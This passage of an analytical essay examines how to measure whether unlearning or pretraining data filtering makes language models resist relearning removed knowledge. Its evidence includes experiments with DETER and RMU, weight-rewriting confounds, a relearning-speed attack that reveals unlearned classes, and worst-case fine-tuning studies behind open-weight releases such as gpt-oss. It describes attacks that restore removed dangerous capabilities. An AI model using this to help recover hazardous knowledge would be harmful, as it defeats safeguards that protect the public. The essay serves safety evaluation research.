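Suppression worked much better during pretraining than afterward. Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent with the same documents to a finished filtered model with 521 million weights. This model needed at most 6% more tokens than filtering alone, while DETER needed 13.5 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi don't know why, but one possibility is that the rest of the network develops around the suppression during pretraining, so a few fine-tuning steps can't undo it.

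Starting the suppression 60% of the way through pretraining, with the same number of steps, raised the ratio at this size from 13.5 to 16.0, but also did more harm to biology, the closest subject in the retain domain. The late start gave a larger relative gain at the smaller sizes.

DETER's resistance does not come from a high loss before the attack. An optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER normally keeps one set for pretraining and another for suppression. In a test with the smallest model, sharing one set raised the medical loss to 10.99 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 for separate sets. The ratio to filtering was nearly the same, at 1.62 with shared averages and 1.66 with separate ones, and nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of the attack. Sharing also ruined the model's performance on biology.

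### What RMU's starting model changes

RMU's ratio is about 1.5 at the largest size, which seems to contradict the earlier experiments. Its ratio was 0.15 in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, and 0.67 in Rathi and Radford's work on medicine, with document filtering as the baseline.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered, whereas in the other two studies RMU had to hide a subject that the model knew well. An attacker could restore much of that knowledge by undoing the scrambling, so relearning was faster than learning the subject for the first time. A filtered model has little medical knowledge to hide, so an attacker has to undo the scrambling and then teach the model the same material as if it had only been filtered. Adding RMU can therefore hardly make relearning faster than it is with filtering alone.

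The ratio of 1.5 therefore measures only the resistance that RMU adds, which is about 0.05 million tokens, or little more than one training step. The added resistance was this small even though Glarou and Jaggi chose the RMU settings that resisted relearning longest among those with acceptable side effects.

Their design is reasonable for a developer who has already filtered the data and wants to know what to add, but it doesn't test whether RMU can replace filtering. Maiwald and colleagues write that filtering takes orders of magnitude more compute to undo than post-training methods. They are referring to work like *Deep Ignorance*, which applied the post-training methods to a model that knew the subject. Researchers who report a ratio for an unlearning method should state which model they started from.

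### When damage looks like resistance

A broken model can seem very resistant to relearning. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* tested eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B with the same attack, five passes over 50 forget-domain documents. Three of the versions show why a small gain is hard to interpret. The Align-then-Unlearn method changed almost nothing in this experiment.

| Version | Biosecurity accuracy before attack | Biosecurity accuracy after attack | General accuracy before attack | General accuracy after attack |
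|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-then-Unlearn | 69.8% | 70.5% | 65.7% | 66.5% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% |

The original model scored 69.8% on the biosecurity questions and 65.7% on the general ones. Align-then-Unlearn gained almost nothing because it had removed very little, while the gradient-ascent version gained nothing because it could no longer answer questions on any subject. If a never-exposed model had taken the same test and reached some threshold, the gradient-ascent version would have had a ratio well above 1.

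Collapse doesn't reliably prevent relearning. Gradient ascent also reduced Zephyr-7B to 26.3% on the general questions, but the same attack recovered 16.5 points on the forget domain. The study used only one attack budget, so a longer attack might have repaired the Llama version as well.

Damage could also explain the slower relearning in Mandal and Gottwald's experiments with image generators. Their unlearned models relearned the handwritten digit 1 more slowly than a retrained model learned it, but relearned male faces from celebrity photographs faster. Each attack used only 20 images of the removed material. The score is the change in the share of such images in the unlearned model's output, divided by the same change for the retrained model. Values below 1 mean slower relearning, which is the opposite direction from the relearning ratio.

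Mandal and Gottwald's method, UNO, scored 0.27 on digits and 1.36 on faces. Gradient ascent scored 0 on digits, which would be perfect resistance if the model still worked, but its images were unrecognisable. Their distance from real images on a standard quality measure was 612, compared with 21 for the original model and 22 for UNO. Because UNO's images were almost as good as the original model's, a general collapse can't explain its slow relearning.

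The result for digits is still weak evidence of real resistance. Each score comes from a single attack and 128 generated images. The four methods that preserved image quality all scored between 0.26 and 0.29 on digits and between 1.33 and 1.53 on faces. Their close agreement suggests that much of the difference between the datasets comes from something the methods share. This could be the retrained model, since all scores for a dataset use the same run of it as the denominator. If the retrained digit model happened to relearn unusually fast, all four methods would look resistant on digits.

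Checking performance on the retain domain catches a collapse but can miss milder damage. To account for milder damage, a tester needs a control that is damaged about as much, such as the undertrained copies of filtered models that Shilov and colleagues attacked. In a similar comparison from Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, at 521 million weights, DETER, RMU and token filtering all raised loss on general text by 0.03 to 0.04 nats over the unfiltered model. The DETER model took 1.58 million tokens to relearn and the others took less than 0.2 million, so that damage doesn't explain DETER's slower relearning. At the largest size, DETER did less damage than the other two methods to performance on both general text and biology questions.

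General damage therefore explains little of DETER's resistance. Damage to skills that medicine depends on may explain more, since DETER harmed the fields of biology closest to medicine, such as immunology, more than the rest of biology. The line between these two kinds of damage is not sharp. An attacker has to overcome damage to these skills like any other obstacle, but the developer also has to consider how much of the retain domain is lost with them.

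The attacker may also end up with a worse model. When the DETER model with 521 million weights reached the PubMed threshold, its loss on the answers to general exam questions was 0.71 nats per token higher than the unfiltered model's. The filtered model's loss was 0.15 higher at the same threshold. A study that reports only performance on the forget domain after an attack would not show this.

### When the attack is a poor fit

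The earlier toy network, which outputs $abx$, gives the same answers with both weights at 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, so at the same learning rate the output of the version with unequal weights changes about 50 times as much. A tester who used one learning rate for both might conclude that the slower one was resistant.

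Rosati and colleagues showed that a large model can relearn more slowly than a never-exposed one. They took the strongly filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* and rewrote some of the weights without changing what either model computes. Then they fine-tuned the models on biology questions for 293 steps, with three seeds. The original unfiltered model typically reached 60% accuracy on the training questions after 125 steps, and the filtered model after 150. A rewritten version of the unfiltered model took 225 steps.

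The unfiltered model's ratio, with the filtered model as the baseline, therefore rose from 0.83 to 1.5, although nobody had removed anything from the unfiltered model. Rewriting could also speed up learning. One rewritten version of the filtered model ended at 69.3% on the training questions, up from 58.5%. The unfiltered model in its original form ended at 68.9%.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance once a tester takes this effect into account. Their evidence doesn't support that strong a claim. On held-out questions, the sped-up filtered model reached 54.0% and the original unfiltered model 60.0%, though both figures vary by several points between seeds. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000-step attack used by O'Brien and colleagues. A fair ranking would compare the fastest version of each model, but this comparison used the unfiltered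 model in its original form. The experiment does show that a modest ratio from one fixed attack can reflect how the weights happen to be written.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) gives a more general reason to doubt slowness as a defence. It proves that an adaptive attacker can efficiently bypass any mechanism that slows fine-tuning by changing convergence rates. We don't know whether DETER works this way.

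A badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain DETER's ratio of 20, because Glarou and Jaggi tuned their attack to each model. They also used the same optimizer as in pretraining, because a mismatch weakens the attack. But they tested only full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, and used only one kind of text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that LoRA, which trains far fewer weights, restored forgotten knowledge faster and more effectively than full fine-tuning, so a tester can't assume that the attack that changes the most weights is the strongest.

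A longer attack can show whether an obstacle lasts. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest models to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, or about 16 million tokens at 1.03 billion weights. The DETER model remained worse than the document-filtered model at predicting the answers to medical questions. By the end, however, it was no worse at this than the token-filtered model, despite its ninefold advantage over token filtering on the PubMed measure.

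DETER may slow the learning of the papers' style as well as the learning of medicine. If so, the ratio of 20 overstates the protection of medical knowledge. Comparing how much training the models need to relearn medicine, as measured by the questions, would help settle this, but none of the models with 521 million weights was close to the unfiltered model's level on the questions when it reached the PubMed threshold.

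### A flaw for privacy and a gain against misuse

For someone who wants their data deleted, unusually slow relearning is a fault. A model that learns one person's records slowly but comparable records at the normal speed doesn't meet the retraining standard. An observer who knows the normal speed could work out whose records the developer removed. In the one-weight example, the observer could recover the secret itself.

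*Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) describes how an attacker can use relearning speed to find out which class of images a developer has unlearned from a classifier. The attacker fine-tunes the model on each candidate class and measures how quickly it learns. The faster the model learns a class, the more likely that class is the unlearned one. The attack relies on traces that remain after unlearning, which produce a ratio below 1. The same measurements could presumably expose a class with a ratio far above 1, because it would stand out just as clearly.

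Tests based on outputs may not reveal such problems. Mandal and Gottwald also tried to guess from a model's loss whether it had trained on a given image. For male faces, the guesses were close to chance for every unlearned model, although those models relearned those faces faster than the retrained model did. The guesses were no better for the original model, which had trained on the images, so this test was very unlikely to detect any information left in the unlearned models.

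A privacy method should therefore aim for a ratio of 1. Tran and Woo's method seeks the longest possible delay, so it can overshoot that ratio. At each step, it raises the loss on the forgotten data and mixes fresh random numbers into the weights. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the predictions of models that judge from video how engaged people are. It compares each unlearned model with one retrained without the removed people, because an update can easily ruin the predictions for those people without bringing the model any closer to the retrained one.

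Slower relearning is useful against misuse because an attacker has to pay for the extra training. The slowness can also reveal that virology knowledge was removed from the model, but the developer has no reason to hide the removal and may well advertise it.

A 20-fold increase in the training needed to relearn a subject matters more when the subject is hard to learn in the first place. Twenty times 0.10 million tokens is only 2 million, which is still trivial. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had not caught up after 305 million tokens. If DETER also multiplied the training they needed by 20, an attacker would need more than 6 billion tokens of forget-domain training, which would be a serious obstacle for anyone with few suitable documents. Nobody has yet tried DETER on a model of that size or on a dangerous subject.

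## Which comparison fits which decision

People with different questions may look at the same relearning curves but need different comparisons. Someone who has asked a company to delete their records wants to know what is left in the model, while an official deciding whether a model's weights are safe to publish wants to know what other people could do with it.

The never-exposed model is the right control for testing a claim that a developer deleted some data, or that an unlearning method removes knowledge instead of hiding it. Both claims are about what the model would be like without the forget domain, so other companies' models are irrelevant. Even if all of those models know virology, that doesn't show whether an unlearned model has kept any of its virology knowledge.

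An official deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know the total resources an attacker would need to reach a dangerous level of ability, and whether another method would require fewer. It matters little for this decision whether the attacker recovers old knowledge or teaches the model something new.

### The best model already available

Let $L$ be a dangerous level of ability. An attacker can reach it by training the newly released model, at a cost of $C_{\text{new}}(L)$. The attacker could instead download another open model, trick a closed one into answering, or train a model from scratch. If $C_{\text{other}}(L)$ is the cost of the cheapest of these alternatives, the barrier the attacker faces is

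$$B(L) = \min\{\,C_{\text{new}}(L),\; C_{\text{other}}(L)\,\}$$

Suppose restoring virology to the new model costs $5,000, but bringing another open model to the same level costs only $500. The barrier to an attacker is $500 with or without the release, and better unlearning that raised the $5,000 to $1 million would not change it. If every alternative cost at least $2 million, the same unlearning would raise the barrier from $5,000 to $1 million. The relearning ratio is the same in both cases, so the official can't use it to determine which one applies. The official also needs another baseline, the most capable model the attacker could already use.

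The cost of training a model from scratch also limits how much protection any safeguard can provide, because nobody would pay more to retrain a model than to build a new one. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* makes this point and uses estimates from the research group Epoch to show how fast the limit is falling. The effective cost of training a given model falls 1.4-fold a year if only hardware improves and 4.2-fold if algorithms improve too. A safeguard that should still cost an attacker $10,000 to break in three years would therefore have to cost about $27,000 to break today at the slower rate and about $740,000 at the faster one. The essay estimates that the 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $200, far below either figure, although the filtered models had not fully relearned by the end of it.

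### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both kinds of evidence when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is an absolute standard, which for biology means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company also compared the model with the best one already available, asking whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

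To answer these questions, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as they could in each field. They assumed an attacker who had expert skills and a seven-figure compute budget but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they also compared them with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

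The worst-case biology model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It usually beat the open models, but not by much. It was level with Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and within noise of all three open models on long written answers. It was clearly better than the open models only on a new set of troubleshooting questions. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged three to five points more than DeepSeek with web browsing. In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3, and none of the models, including o3, could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

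Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

The rival open models had not been fine-tuned, so the comparison underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This error makes the estimate of added risk cautious, because a fully fine-tuned DeepSeek might have closed the gap, and the release would then have added even less risk.

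The study by Wallace and colleagues doesn't show how much biology gpt-oss lost through filtering, or how quickly it would relearn it. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous biosecurity text and roughly halved several biology datasets. As a substitute for an unmodified model, the study used o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the halving seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues took this as a hint that an attacker would gain little from further pretraining on biology text. The hint is weak, because half of a large biology collection may teach nearly as much as all of it, and because the two models differ in other ways. Wallace and colleagues also say that training on the filtered-out documents might have raised the scores further.

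Comparison with a never-exposed gpt-oss would have shown how much the filter had achieved, but it probably wouldn't have changed the decision, which depended on whether the worst-case model was below the dangerous level.

### When the baseline moves

Comparing a new model with the best available one misses how risk accumulates across releases. If each new open model is three points more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully call the added risk small, but after ten releases the best open model is 30 points more capable. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

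A year later, Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made a similar comparison for its open model Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a worst-case fine-tuning study, the company's own tests and tests by four outside organisations, and concludes that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. But it calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether an existing harmful capability might become easier to use because Inkling handles several media or is easy to customise.

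Governments now make such comparisons too. NIST, the US standards agency, reports tests of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 by American and British evaluators. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, on other preliminary hacking tests. Whether it gave attackers anything new therefore depends partly on whether they could already use the closed US models, whose developers can monitor customers and cut them off.

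The baseline has risen quickly. In April 2026, according to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and written working exploits without human guidance. By October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judged that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had crossed the same threshold. Lambert thinks society can cope with this if it does expensive work on software, but is nervous about the prediction. Either way, a new model "no more dangerous than what is already available" could be a capable hacker in late 2026, whereas a model that met the same standard in August 2025 couldn't have finished the simulated attack.

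### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

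| Model used for comparison | Its score | Released model's score relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5 points lower |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 4.7 points lower |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 47.7 points higher |

Moonshot's new model is worse at hacking than the version without the cuts, which is how the headline of AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the release. It also solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The comparison with the version without the cuts isolates the effect of removing the material, while the comparison with the predecessor shows how much more capable Moonshot's open models have become. The score would have risen by 57.2 points without the cuts, so they took away about a sixth of the increase.

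Moonshot stated that it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and the fair way to test this is to compare its model with DeepSeek's. Without the removal, Moonshot's model would have beaten DeepSeek's by 4.8 points, but the released version scores below it. By this measure the removal achieved its purpose, at least on one test and against one rival.

None of these comparisons measures relearning. They use the models as their developers trained them, so they don't show how much further training on hacking material would bring the released model back to 90.5%. Kimi K3 also can't stand in for a never-exposed model, because it could already solve a third of the tasks. Constantin reports that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top, so Moonshot can have removed the material only from that later training, and K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned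 about hacking.

A relearning test would be easy to define, with 90.5% as the recovery threshold, but the result would matter less than usual for the release decision. An attacker who wants a model that solves 85% of such tasks can download DeepSeek's instead of retraining Moonshot's. Slow relearning would hinder only attackers who want a model that scores between 85.7% and 90.5%, and only until someone publishes a better open model.

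### Whether filtering is worth its cost

People often disagree about filtering because they compare it with different things. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with other safeguards built into open weights and find that it performs far better. This comparison is the relevant one for a developer who will publish the weights, because only built-in safeguards are released with them.

A company that keeps its weights can also screen conversations and refuse customers. It will want to know how much protection filtering adds to those measures, and whether that justifies a model that knows less biology and chemistry. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic in which researchers filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch. Filtering cut above-chance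 accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by a third and preserved useful abilities. Two thirds of that accuracy remained, so the company would still need its other safeguards. Someone who favours filtering can reply that those safeguards disappear if a thief copies the weights.

Web search weakens the case for filtering in both settings, because a filtered model can still use the documents it finds. To judge protection against misuse, a tester should therefore compare filtered and unfiltered models that both have search tools. That test wouldn't help someone who wants to know what is in the weights.

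### Who could supply a never-exposed frontier model

Only a few companies could afford the second pretraining run needed to produce a never-exposed frontier model. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "could absolutely do this" but are very secretive about pretraining. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no model provider that had described its filtering methods, the amount of data removed, and the effect on capabilities.

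A company could keep its models secret and still test them by attacking both itself, or letting a government institute do so, and publishing only the relearning curves and the size of the attack. Moonshot's two versions of K3.1 Pro show that a developer will sometimes train a pair at this scale, though only for the later part of training.

A company could also get the comparison as a by-product if it pretrained a model on filtered data for general use, then continued training a copy on the withheld documents for approved biologists. The general model would be the baseline, and training the copy would be a full-scale relearning run. The company would only have to record the copy's learning curve, then train an unlearned model on the same documents. But it would need an unmodified model to apply unlearning to, so the method saves money only if the company has one anyway.

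### Whether small models can stand in

Small never-exposed models can show that a method fails. If RMU leaves a large head start in a model with 250 million weights, a developer has no good reason to trust it in one with a trillion. Success in small models is weaker evidence about large ones, because the relearning ratio changes with size, in different directions for different methods. The trends that Rathi and Radford found imply that RMU's ratio to a filtered model falls as models grow, so tests on small models overstate how well it would resist relearning in frontier models. DETER's ratio rises with size, so the same tests would understate its resistance.

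Absolute costs are harder still to predict. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* suggests a simple rule for how the cost $C$ of undoing a safeguard changes with the number of weights $N$:

$$C = C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{k}$$

$C_0$ is the measured compute for a model with $N_0$ weights. In the protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, the compute for recovery grew with an exponent $k$ of about 1.2 to 1.5 between 150 million and 3 billion weights. For the filtered medical models of Glarou and Jaggi, $k$ was about 0.9. For a model a thousand times larger, a $k$ of 0.9 multiplies the compute by about 500, and a $k$ of 1.5 multiplies it by about 30,000. These experiments had different subjects and thresholds, so the exponent for virology in a frontier language model is unknown. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,500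 times as many.

Small model pairs at four or five sizes are much more useful than a single pair, because they at least show whether the ratio rises or falls with size. The developer can then check the trend against the largest pair it has the budget to train.

For separate facts, a developer might not need a separate never-exposed model. Before pretraining, it could write several hundred invented facts, include a random half in the training data and withhold the rest. After unlearning the included half, it would train one copy of the model on those facts and another on the withheld facts, then compare the learning curves. The withheld facts serve as the never-exposed baseline, and because both copies start from the same network, general damage from unlearning should slow them about equally. This would test the unlearning method at full scale, but only on isolated facts, not on a connected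 subject such as virology.
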